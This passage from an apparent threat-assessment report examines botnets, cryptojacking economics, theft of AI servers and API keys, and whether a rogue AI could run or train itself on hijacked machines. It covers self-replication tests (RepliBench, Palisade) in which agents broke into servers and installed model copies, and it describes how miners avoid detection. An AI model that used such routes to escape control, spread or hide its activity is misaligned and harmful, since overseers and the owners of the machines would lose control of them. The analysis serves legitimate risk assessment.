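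These cases show that most botnets depend on rented equipment, but not what share of it belongs to bulletproof hosts. Many operators may prefer ordinary providers, which are cheaper and don't attract investigators. If so, botnets have partly replaced specialized havens but still depend on hosting companies.

### Whether wide distribution protects a botnet

No raid can reach all of a botnet's machines, which is one argument for botnets, but police rarely need to reach them. NetNut lost nearly all its addresses within three days, although nobody entered the homes where the devices were. It lost almost as large a share of its capacity as CyberBunker did.

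Havens, too, usually close without a raid. Of the hosts in the table, only CyberBunker was shut down by one. The others were no longer tolerated by a landlord, or lost a carrier or a web address. A botnet's operator can lose control of his bots in much the same way.

Wide distribution helps more with recovery. Emotet was back in ten months and Qakbot in less than four, whereas McColo came back for only a few hours. A botnet operator can buy new infections from many sellers, but the owner of a notorious data center has to find another carrier willing to accept it. Most of this advantage disappears if botnets are compared with a haven's customers rather than its owner. The Russian Business Network's customers needed only days to move, and competitors quickly offered to take on Aeza's customers after the arrests there in 2025. A criminal who rents hosting can replace a host as easily as a bot,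 unless his malware contains the old host's address.

### Whether havens protect people and hardware better

The argument for havens is that they protect people and can hold powerful, dependable machines. The evidence suggests that countries protect people better than buildings do. Russia has kept several named operators out of foreign courts, and state hackers need only their own government's protection. CyberBunker's thick walls did not protect its staff, who were subject to German law.

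A country can also protect people without protecting their equipment. The Russian authorities closed the Russian Business Network when it became an embarrassment, but hackers could still live and work in Russia. A hacker with a laptop in an apartment is easier to overlook than a network that researchers around the world are complaining about.

A data center offers hardware that a botnet can't. CyberBunker's 403 servers could run continuously on a dependable power supply, and the people who controlled them could repair them. But the servers were all in one place, and police seized them in one operation. An operator who wants powerful machines therefore runs a greater risk of losing everything at once, unless he pays to spread them over several sites.

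### Whether each needs the other

McColo is the best evidence that botnets and havens depend on each other. Hundreds of thousands of infected computers were useless while this one company's servers were offline, and started working again as soon as the servers came back. Havens also earned money from botnet operators.

But the strict version of this argument is wrong. 911 S5 ran for years without a safe-harbor state and leased about half its servers from American companies. Some peer-to-peer botnets had no central servers to lose. HavenCo failed for reasons that had little to do with botnets.

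The record better supports a weaker claim, that criminals still need territory mainly for themselves and much less for their machines. Most botnets need some servers that their operators can replace quickly, and ordinary hosting companies can provide these, often without knowing what they are for. An operator whose name is known also needs somewhere to live where police won't arrest him, and only a government can provide that for long.

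## Cryptojacking: how much computing power thieves obtain

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. A residential proxy takes almost no computing power from a hijacked device, but cryptojacking takes as much as the thief will risk using. It also leaves payment records, so it provides the best evidence of how much computing power criminals can steal.

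### Why thieves mine Monero

Cryptocurrency miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on their hash rate, the number of guesses their machines make per second. Most miners join a pool, which combines their work and divides the coins according to how much each contributed.

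Home computers can no longer compete at mining Bitcoin, because professional miners use chips built only for that task. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) reports total earnings of less than $5,000 for the Bitcoin wallets found in malware.

Monero, released in 2014, uses a puzzle that needs memory as well as processing power, so specialized chips have much less of an advantage. Its developers used to change the puzzle periodically to discourage such chips, and in late 2019 they adopted one designed for ordinary processors. Monero also hides transactions, which makes a thief's money harder to trace.

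Starting up costs little. On criminal forums, a Monero miner disguised to get past antivirus software cost $35 on average.

### What a decade of malware earned

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected about 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to 2019, and identified 1.2 million as miners or their supporting programs. A miner has to give its pool a wallet address to receive coins, so the researchers could extract these addresses from the malware and check how much the pools had paid to them. This is much more reliable than guessing the earnings from the number of victims.

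The researchers grouped the samples into 2,235 Monero campaigns, which together had mined about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37 percent of the Monero in circulation. Since miners earn coins in proportion to their work, criminals had supplied roughly that share of Monero's mining power. The true share was probably higher, because Minergate, a pool popular with criminals, didn't publish its payments. The researchers valued the coins at $58 million, but Monero's price had varied enormously and nobody knows when the criminals sold them.

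About 90 percent of campaigns mined less than 100 Monero each, while the ten largest mined 60 percent of the total. The most successful, called Freebuf, had mined more than 163,000 Monero. According to a pool operator, one of Freebuf's seven wallets had received work from 5,352 IP addresses and another from 8,099.

Mining pools can disrupt these operations by banning a wallet that too many machines use. Forum users therefore advised keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 bots, or sending all the bots' work through one proxy so that it appeared to come from a single machine. When the researchers reported Freebuf's wallets, one pool banned two of them and the operator moved to another pool.

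Changes to Monero's puzzle seem to have done more damage, since each one forced operators to update every bot. Only 28 percent of the campaigns were still active after the April 2018 change, 11 percent after the next in October, and 3.5 percent after a third in March 2019. Some would have ended anyway, and others may have needed more time to update. A bot with an outdated miner keeps running but earns its operator nothing, while the victim still pays for the electricity.

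### Smominru and Retadup

Smominru, one of the largest known mining botnets, spread among Windows machines partly through EternalBlue, an attack tool allegedly developed by the US National Security Agency. In early 2018 it was mining about 24 Monero a day, then worth $8,500, according to *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* by the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint and its partners used a sinkhole to count more than 526,000 infected machines, most of them probably servers.

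The mining pool banned the botnet's wallet at Proofpoint's request. The operators registered new domains, opened a new wallet at the same pool and soon recovered about two thirds of their hash rate.

Smominru was still spreading in August 2019, when it infected 90,000 machines. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) drew on records from one of the operators' servers. Most of the infected machines were small servers with one to four processor cores, and just over 200 had more than eight. The infected machines belonged to more than 4,900 separate networks, which doesn't matter for mining because each machine can make its guesses alone. An AI model is harder to divide this way because it needs enough memory to hold its weights.

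Retadup, a worm that installed a Monero miner, infected mostly home-type PCs in Latin America. According to SecurityWeek, more than 85 percent of its victims had no security software beyond what came with Windows. Tripwire's *Joint effort neutralized over 850K infections of Retadup worm* reports that more than half ran Windows 7, which was ten years old by then.

The antivirus company Avast found a flaw in the bots' communications that would let anyone who controlled their main server order them to delete the malware. Most of the servers were in France. On July 2, 2019, the French Gendarmerie replaced the main one with a server that gave this order, and several thousand bots connected in the first second. The FBI helped with servers in the United States, and by July 8 the operators had lost all control. TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers*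 reports that more than 850,000 machines had connected by August 19, but that police had made no arrests.

Thieves who can run a miner on a computer can usually run other programs on it too. Avast was less worried about the mining than about what the operators might do next, since they could have installed destructive malware on hundreds of thousands of computers.

### What one stolen machine earns

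Smominru's $8,500 a day comes to 1.6 cents per machine, or about $6 per machine a year. SecurityWeek reported a 2018 estimate by Talos, Cisco's security research group, of $90,000 a year from 1,000 machines. That is 25 cents per machine per day, 15 times Smominru's yield. Smominru's figure is observed income divided by all the infected machines counted, including any that were switched off or not mining, so it is the better guide to what an operator gets from a large botnet.

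A miner's daily income can be calculated as

income = (*N* × *h* / *H*) × *R* × *P*

where *N* is the number of machines, *h* the hash rate of each, *H* the hash rate of all Monero miners together, *R* the number of coins the network pays out per day and *P* the price of a coin.

This example uses round, invented values for the machines and the market. A thief has 10,000 machines, each making 1,000 guesses a second. All miners together make 5 billion guesses a second, the network pays out 432 Monero a day, and a coin costs $300.

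- The thief's share of the hash rate is 10 million / 5 billion, or 0.2 percent.
- He receives 0.2 percent of 432 coins, which is 0.864 Monero.
- At $300 each, these are worth $259 a day, or 2.6 cents per machine.

If similar small servers rent for $5 a month, renting all 10,000 would cost about $1,640 a day. The thief's income would pay for fewer than 1,600 of them. Renting servers to mine would lose money, so mining on such machines makes sense only for someone who doesn't pay for them or their electricity.

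A higher coin price helps thieves less than the formula suggests. When the price rises, honest miners add machines, *H* goes up, and each stolen machine earns a smaller share.

Recent earnings can be even lower. In 2026 the security company Darktrace observed a botnet of 91 machines that had earned its operators about £5 in total, or about five pence per machine, according to Security Buzz's *How a Single AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet*. An AI model had written the malware, so the labor cost almost nothing, which may explain why the operators thought the botnet was worth building.

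These sums measure only what mining pays. Someone with a more valuable use for the hijacked processors could get more from them.

### ShadowRay

Thieves can get more computing power by hijacking better machines. Companies that develop AI often use Ray, an open-source program, to spread work across many servers. Ray runs any job it receives without requiring a password because its developers intended it for closed networks, but many users have left it open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of these servers in a campaign it called ShadowRay.

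*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) traces a second wave, by different attackers, back to perhaps September 2024. By November 2025 more than 200,000 Ray servers were visible on the internet, up from a few thousand. That count includes decoys and servers that nobody had hijacked, so it indicates the number of possible targets, not the size of the botnet.

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. That is about $8,200 a day, nearly as much as the Smominru botnet earned daily from half a million machines.

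The attackers particularly wanted clusters with Nvidia A100 GPUs. GPUs are chips that do many calculations at once, and most large AI models run on them. On one cluster, a program was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's display showed the GPUs as idle.

Renting an A100 costs the victim $3 to $4 an hour. Lumelsky and Elbaz call GPU mining "a goldmine" because of that price, but the thief presumably earns no more than that from mining, since otherwise anyone could rent an A100 and mine at a profit. The attackers reached first place among more than 100 miners in one pool, but Lumelsky and Elbaz give no figure for their income.

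The attackers also replaced lost infrastructure quickly. They stored their programs on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, until it removed their account on November 5. By November 10 they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on November 17, and they opened a new account within two hours.

The victims faced other dangers besides mining. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, AI models and data.

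### PoeLLM and the exposed AI servers

Attackers have since turned to smaller AI servers, which are easier to find. Many run Ollama, a program that lets people download open-weight models and run them on their own hardware. Akamai, an internet services company, set up a decoy Ollama server and caught an attack that installed a Monero miner. The malware sent its mining traffic through a peer-to-peer network. Because the victim was a decoy, the case doesn't show how many real servers the attackers infected.

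Better figures are available for PoeLLM, a botnet that Lumen's Black Lotus Labs described in October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that the botnet had been running since April, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Many of the infected servers ran Ollama or LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a code management tool.

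The PoeLLM bots find their control server by reading a poem on GitHub. Four words in the poem stand for the four numbers of the server's IP address, and the operator changes them when the address changes. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs says researchers would have no reason to suspect the poem unless they also had the malware.

The botnet has infected more than 3,400 servers since April. *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the attack peaked in June at nearly 2,200 infected servers, with up to 800 active in a day. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware) adds that LiteLLM's developers had probably fixed the flaw the attackers used in April, so many owners could have prevented the infection by updating.

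PoeLLM's operator has competition from NadMesh, a botnet that searches for AI servers before any other target and was still small in July 2026, according to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis written by the AI model Claude, describes malware that has offered Ollama servers a fake AI model since mid-November to plant mining software on them. Like PoeLLM, this malware reads its server's address from poems, so it may come from PoeLLM's operator or an imitator.

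None of these reports gives a GPU count for a whole campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz show A100 clusters but give no total, and the published accounts of PoeLLM list the victims' software, not their hardware. An "AI server" may have no GPU, since LiteLLM can forward requests to models that run elsewhere and Ollama can run small models on an ordinary processor. A server's location doesn't show whether it has a GPU either. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found that 32 percent of exposed Ollama servers were with the largest cloud companies and another 32 percent were on telecom or home networks, where a machine could be anything from a powerful gaming PC to an old laptop. PoeLLM's 3,400 servers may therefore have contained very few of the GPUs that large models need.

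### Stealing access to AI models

A thief can get an AI model's output without controlling the computer it runs on, either by sending requests to someone's unprotected server or by using a key stolen from a company that pays for a commercial model. Security companies call both practices LLMjacking, after "large language model". In *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, Kaspersky expects both to grow as computing for AI becomes more expensive.

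*LLMjacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, pose as a powerful AI server. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed the machine within three hours, and it received 113,000 requests in a month. About 23 percent of the traffic consisted of attempts to find or exploit AI services. The intruders asked the supposed model to write erotic novels and process social media data, among other things, but didn't try to take over the machine.

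GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Most came from two campaigns. The first tried more than 70 models, looking for badly configured servers that would give free access to paid services, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). But GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* concludes that the people behind the second were probably security researchers or bug hunters, so the total overstates the number of attempted thefts.

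Gateways such as LiteLLM attract both kinds of thief because they can hold the keys to several paid services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who collected login details from LiteLLM gateways and also mined cryptocurrency on them.

A stolen key can let a thief use a far more capable model than any hijacked laptop could run, on hardware that the provider maintains. But the provider can cancel the key at any time, and the thief gets only the model's output, not its weights or control of the hardware.

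### How victims notice

Mining is harder to hide than relaying traffic. A home user may notice that the computer is slow, hot and noisy, while a company may first notice a higher electricity or cloud bill. Constant heavy use also wears out hardware.

Thieves can hide their mining by using less of a machine's computing power, but this also lowers their income. The miner that Akamai caught used at most 50 percent of the processor, and the ShadowRay attackers aimed for 60 percent, although some of the machines they hijacked ran at full load. Other miners run only when the owner is away, or stop when someone opens Task Manager, the Windows program that shows what is using the processor.

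The best figures on how long infections last come from Vollgar, a mining campaign against Microsoft database servers. Help Net Security's *Are your MS SQL servers part of a cryptomining botnet?* reports that administrators cleaned 61.5 percent of the infected machines within two days and the rest in three to 14 days. Akamai says some infections lasted longer than two weeks and suggests these servers may have had no antivirus software.

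If infections lasted one day on average on the quickly cleaned machines and eight days on the others, the overall average was 3.7 days. An operator would need about 2,700 new infections a day to maintain 10,000 infected machines at that rate, but only 120 at the loss rate estimated for GameOver Zeus.

Reinfection, which also kept Conficker going, can help a cryptojacking campaign last far longer than any one infection. Ten percent of Vollgar's victims were reinfected, as were a quarter of Smominru's in August 2019. Eight of the 15 most profitable campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied had run for about four years.

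### How rival gangs evict each other

Two miners sharing a processor each get about half as much work done as they would alone, so miners routinely attack their rivals. Proxy companies have less reason to do this, since three of them can share one television box without interfering with each other.

Smominru stopped other gangs' programs, deleted the tasks that would have restarted them, and changed the passwords on their secret accounts. It then blocked some of the network connections through which it and others broke in, which made the machine more secure against such break-ins than its owner had left it.

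The ShadowRay attackers also blocked access to rival mining pools, so that a competitor who got in later would earn nothing. They used hijacked servers for denial-of-service attacks, possibly against those pools. The malware that Rogue Authority examined exists partly to protect a tool that removes other miners.

Some of ShadowRay's scripts shut down any program other than their own miner that used more than 25 percent of the processor, whether or not it was a miner. On some servers, this stopped the owners' legitimate work. The scripts would probably also have shut down an AI model running secretly on the same machine.

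## What AI models can run on hijacked machines

A cryptocurrency miner runs on almost any computer, but an AI model needs its weights in memory to run, and most devices in the botnets described so far have too little memory for a capable model.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights consist of numbers called parameters, and the memory they need is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

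A common format stores each model parameter in two bytes. Users can round each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, which cuts the memory needed by three quarters but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 4 GB instead of 16 GB.

The open-weight models of 2026 vary widely in size. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small one, has 27 billion parameters and needs about 14 GB at half a byte per parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and needs about 1,400 GB at the same precision. It uses only about 104 billion parameters for each word fragment it writes, but it uses different ones from one fragment to the next, so all of them have to be available. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) makes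 the same point about the model's predecessor, which was equally large.

The largest open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

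The table below uses typical memory sizes for each kind of device, not measurements from any botnet. The last column assumes that each parameter takes half a byte and that the weights fill all of the memory.

| Device | Memory a hijacker might use | Largest model whose weights would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Home router | 0.1 GB | 200 million parameters |
| Television box | 1 GB | 2 billion |
| Office computer | 8 GB | 16 billion |
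| Gaming PC with a high-end graphics card | 24–32 GB | 48–64 billion |
| Server with one data-center GPU | 80 GB | 160 billion |
| Server with eight such GPUs | 640 GB | 1.3 trillion |

These limits are too generous, because a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI allowed about 9 GB for this and other overhead, and concluded that a 24 GB card could run a model of about 27 billion parameters and a 32 GB card one of about 40 billion. Epoch AI assumed a fairly short text of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). An AI agent working through a long task may produce 20,000 tokens or more, which would raise the working memory alone to about 16 GB and leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on the 24 GB card.

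The 1.3 million television boxes in the XCPE botnet could therefore run only very small models, and the routers used by Volt Typhoon could run practically no models. An office computer could run a modest model, though slowly if it has no GPU. Researchers who want a small model to work well as an agent tend to use much better hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested self-replication with models of 27 and 35 billion parameters on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, and with a model of 122 billion on two such GPUs.

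A rogue AI as large as K3.1 Pro would need three eight-GPU servers working together to run a copy of itself, because its weights would not fit on one. It could install a smaller model on a hijacked office computer, but that would be a different and less capable system.

### Splitting a model over home computers

An operator without GPU servers might try to divide a large model among many ordinary computers. A model with a trillion parameters at half a byte each takes up 500 GB, so it would need 63 machines with 8 GB free on each. Each machine would hold a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.

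The machines have to work on each word fragment in turn, because each layer uses the result of the one before. If passing a result from one home to the next takes 50 milliseconds, a full trip around the 63 machines to produce one fragment takes 3.15 seconds. The model can't start the next fragment until that one is finished, so an answer of 1,000 fragments, or about 750 words, takes 53 minutes. An answer of 20,000 fragments takes more than 17 hours.

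This figure includes only the delay between homes. An office computer might read its memory at 50 GB a second, so reading 8 GB of weights would add 0.16 seconds per machine, or 10 seconds per fragment for the whole chain. A model like K3.1 Pro, which uses about 4 percent of its weights at a time, would spend much less time reading memory. But it would need 175 machines, and the delay between them would total almost 9 seconds.

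The machines also have to stay on. If each has a 98 percent chance of staying on for an hour, the chance that all 63 do is 0.98⁶³, or about 28 percent. On average, one would drop out every 47 minutes, so even the 1,000-fragment answer would finish without interruption about a third of the time. The 20,000-fragment answer would have about a one in five billion chance of doing so.

The 98 percent figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Victims of the Vollgar mining campaign cleaned their servers after an estimated 3.7 days on average, which implies that each machine has a 98.9 percent chance of lasting an hour. All 63 machines would then last an hour about half the time. But this estimate comes from servers and ignores machines being switched off, which home users do every day.

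Spare copies would solve much of this problem. If two machines hold each part of the model, the chain breaks only when both machines in a pair fail. The chance of that in an hour is 0.02², or 0.04 percent, for each pair, so the chance that all 63 parts stay available for the hour is about 97.5 percent. This would require twice as many machines, and some work would still be lost whenever one failed, because its working memory would disappear with it. Replacing a lost machine would also mean sending its 8 GB of weights to a new one, which takes about 18 minutes from a home that uploads at 60 megabits a second.

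| Hardware for a trillion-parameter model | Machines | Delay per word fragment | Chance of an hour without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers, one copy of each part | 63 | 3.2 seconds | 28% |
| Office computers, two copies of each part | 126 | 3.2 seconds | 97.5% |
| Gaming PCs with 24 GB cards, one copy | 21 | 1.1 seconds | 65% |
| One server with eight 80 GB GPUs | 1 | No delay between homes | 98% |

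The calculation for spare copies assumes that machines fail independently, but many owners in one time zone turn their machines off at about the same time when they go to bed. A takedown would be worse, because it would cut the operator off from his bots and stop both copies at once.

Batching, or working on many texts at once, would increase the machines' total output but wouldn't speed up any single text. Each machine in the chain handles a fragment briefly and then waits about three seconds for the next. With 63 texts in progress, the chain could produce about 20 fragments a second in total. This would help a criminal who wanted thousands of separate phishing messages, but it would do little for an AI system working out a long plan, because each step depends on the last. Each additional text also needs its own working memory, which leaves less room for the model's weights.

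A single eight-GPU server therefore does the work of at least 63 office computers, and far faster. An operator who wanted to run a large model would do better to look for such a server than to infect devices in another million homes.

### How many AI servers are within reach

The most thorough published scan for exposed AI servers looked for Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models and that several mining campaigns have attacked. Over 293 days, SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. But 36 percent appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. About 5,000 hosts were capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87 percent.

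SentinelOne counted hosts but not their GPUs, so the best clue to the hardware is the size of the models on it. The most common range was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26 percent of hosts, and the next most common sizes were smaller. Of the compression formats the scan recorded, 72 percent were four-bit. A four-bit model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 GB, so most of these machines may be no better than a good home computer. Some owners probably run small models on powerful servers, but these figures don't show how many.

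Even on the generous assumption that each of the 5,000 dependable hosts had one H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, together they would have about 0.03 percent of the world's computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated the world total as equal to 15.7 million H100s. The largest single data centers had about 60 times as much computing power as all 5,000 hosts together.

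Ray clusters like those hijacked in the ShadowRay campaign may be better targets for running large models. Even a few clusters the size of the largest ones hijacked could matter more to a rogue AI than all the exposed Ollama hosts in private homes combined.

A stranger who can send requests to an open Ollama host usually still has to break in before he can install his own model. Nearly half of the hosts in the scan advertised that their models could use outside tools, which may include running code, and this may make those hosts easier to break into. Many hosts also used the same few models in the same format, so a single flaw could let an attacker into a large number of them at once.

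### Training over the internet

Training a new model on hijacked machines would be much harder than running an existing one. In the simplest method of distributed training, each machine stores a full copy of the model, trains it on a different batch of data, and then exchanges an update about as large as the model. Epoch AI calculated that for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), one exchange over home connections that upload at 60 megabits a second would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

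Researchers have found ways to send much less data. Participants can train alone for up to 500 steps before they exchange anything, round the numbers they send, and keep calculating while the data travels. Streaming DiLoCo, which combines these methods, cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold. That would only reduce the 5,000 years to 50, but Epoch AI expects that developers could combine further methods and eventually train very large models over the internet, with some loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 of them would need six times as much computing as one data center to reach the same result.

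Willing participants had not come close to that scale by the end of 2025. The largest models trained from scratch in this way had between 8 and 40 billion parameters, among them Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion. Training them took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. A model with 72 billion parameters was still being trained. The scale of such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends held, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would hold, mainly because gathering enough hardware is hard.

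Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak. A botnet training a model at that speed could in principle perform as many calculations in about 100 days as went into training GPT-4. But dividing the work would be harder for the botnet, because its machines would have to exchange updates to a shared model, which Folding@home's computers didn't have to do.

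Epoch AI thinks good engineering can solve the problems of unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants. That seems reasonable for volunteers, who leave their computers on and don't mind the heat. But a hijacked computer training a model at full load would be as easy to notice as one mining cryptocurrency, and its constant uploading would disrupt the household's video calls. Its owner might remove the malware within days, while a large training run takes months.

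Defenders can also join a botnet by deliberately infecting their own computers, as some did to observe Torpig. In a training run, such a computer could return false updates that quietly damaged the model. The operator would have to check the work of thousands of untrusted machines, which would use some of the stolen computing power.

Improving an existing model is easier to divide among machines than training one from scratch. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 participants generated sample answers, and a smaller group used them to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating answers tolerates delay better than exchanging updates does, but each participant still needed enough memory to run the model.

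### Small models are catching up

The memory limits matter less as small models improve. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. On three measures of knowledge and reasoning, the small models reached a given score six to seven months after the leading ones. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the lag was about 12 months but shrinking. If these lags still hold, a gaming PC in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the best ones from between December 2025 and June 2026.

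The true lag is probably longer, because developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and users have found weaknesses that such tests miss. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports that a professional graphics card running Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters paid for itself within three months at his software company. But he could not trust the models to work unsupervised, because they invented facts and got stuck in endless loops, most often when he compressed them to fit consumer cards. Those faults would be especially damaging in an AI with no human operator to restart it.

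More extreme compression lets a model run on more machines, again with some loss of quality. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Qwen 3.8 27B compressed to 7.2 GB, small enough for many ordinary gaming PCs. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the four-bit version but got 12 of 47 test items right, compared with 19. This was one small test, and the whole drop came from a single kind of answer.

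Progress at a fixed memory size has nevertheless been fast. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 points on an index of AI capability. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed for a particular modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 63 office computers today would take seven in a year and one in two years. But the rate comes from older and easier tests, and nobody has shown that it holds for the long, difficult tasks a rogue AI would have to do.

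Many crimes don't need that level of ability. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and fake image campaigns modeled on real cases, and found that ten V100s, a type of GPU first sold in 2017, would be enough for any of them if models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the job.

Better consumer hardware will reach botnets slowly, because botnets tend to consist of old, weak or neglected machines, as Retadup and Smominru did. A new gaming PC with a 32 GB graphics card is more likely to have current security updates, and its owner will probably notice if a game starts to stutter.

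## Tests and cases of AI spreading through compromised computers

A rogue AI would have to break into suitable hardware and set up a working copy of itself there, a process called self-replication. Since 2025, several groups have tested how much of this process AI models can carry out. Most of the experiments measure whether a model succeeds when told to try (capability) and provide much less evidence about whether it would try without being told (propensity).

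### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute first tested separately the steps an AI would need to take to spread to new machines. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, contains 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. None of the leading models of early 2025 could do everything. They were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but had trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

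The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. But a model that can do each part may still fail at the whole task. If four independent stages each succeed half the time, all four succeed only about 6 percent of the time. The institute warned that passing every component test would not guarantee self-replication.

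### Palisade's break-in tests

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence. In each run, they told an AI agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) to break into a second machine, which had a vulnerable web application, and install a working AI model on it. They then left the agent to work alone. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

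| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, because a criminal can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model to comply, and an AI already trying to spread would not refuse. But it greatly raises the success rate for Qwen3.5-122B, which produced a working copy in only 7 percent of its runs when refusals are counted. The samples are also small, so the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 47 percent.

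The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B because they could not copy their own weights, which are on their developers' servers. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one. A rogue Claude would first have to steal its own weights, and might then need much more hardware to run them.

The older models found it easier to break in than to install a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, broke in about as reliably and usually completed the installation too. An AI model is harder to install than ordinary malware because it is much larger. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, and the machine also needs the right software to run them.

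The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different security flaw. Every new copy attacked the next machine without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy.

That run showed that such a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. In separate laboratory tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. At those rates, it would succeed on all three in a row about once in a thousand tries.

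A worm can keep spreading even if most of its attempts fail. If a copy makes *n* attempts before somebody removes it, and each succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *np* new copies on average. The number of copies grows when *np* is greater than 1, which takes four attempts per copy at a 33 percent success rate and 17 at 6 percent.

But these success rates apply only to suitable targets. Suppose one in 1,000 machines a copy examines has both a big enough GPU and a flaw that is easy to exploit. At a 33 percent success rate, the copy would have to examine about 3,000 machines to produce one more copy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and their experiment skipped that search by giving the agent the target's address.

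The targets were also unusually easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the web application held login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the results were less dramatic than they sounded, because the researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems.

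Defenders might notice a real attack because it involves very large file transfers and heavy GPU use. But companies that work with AI routinely do both, so an intruder's activity can look normal. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite found that the typical company takes ten days to discover an intrusion.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

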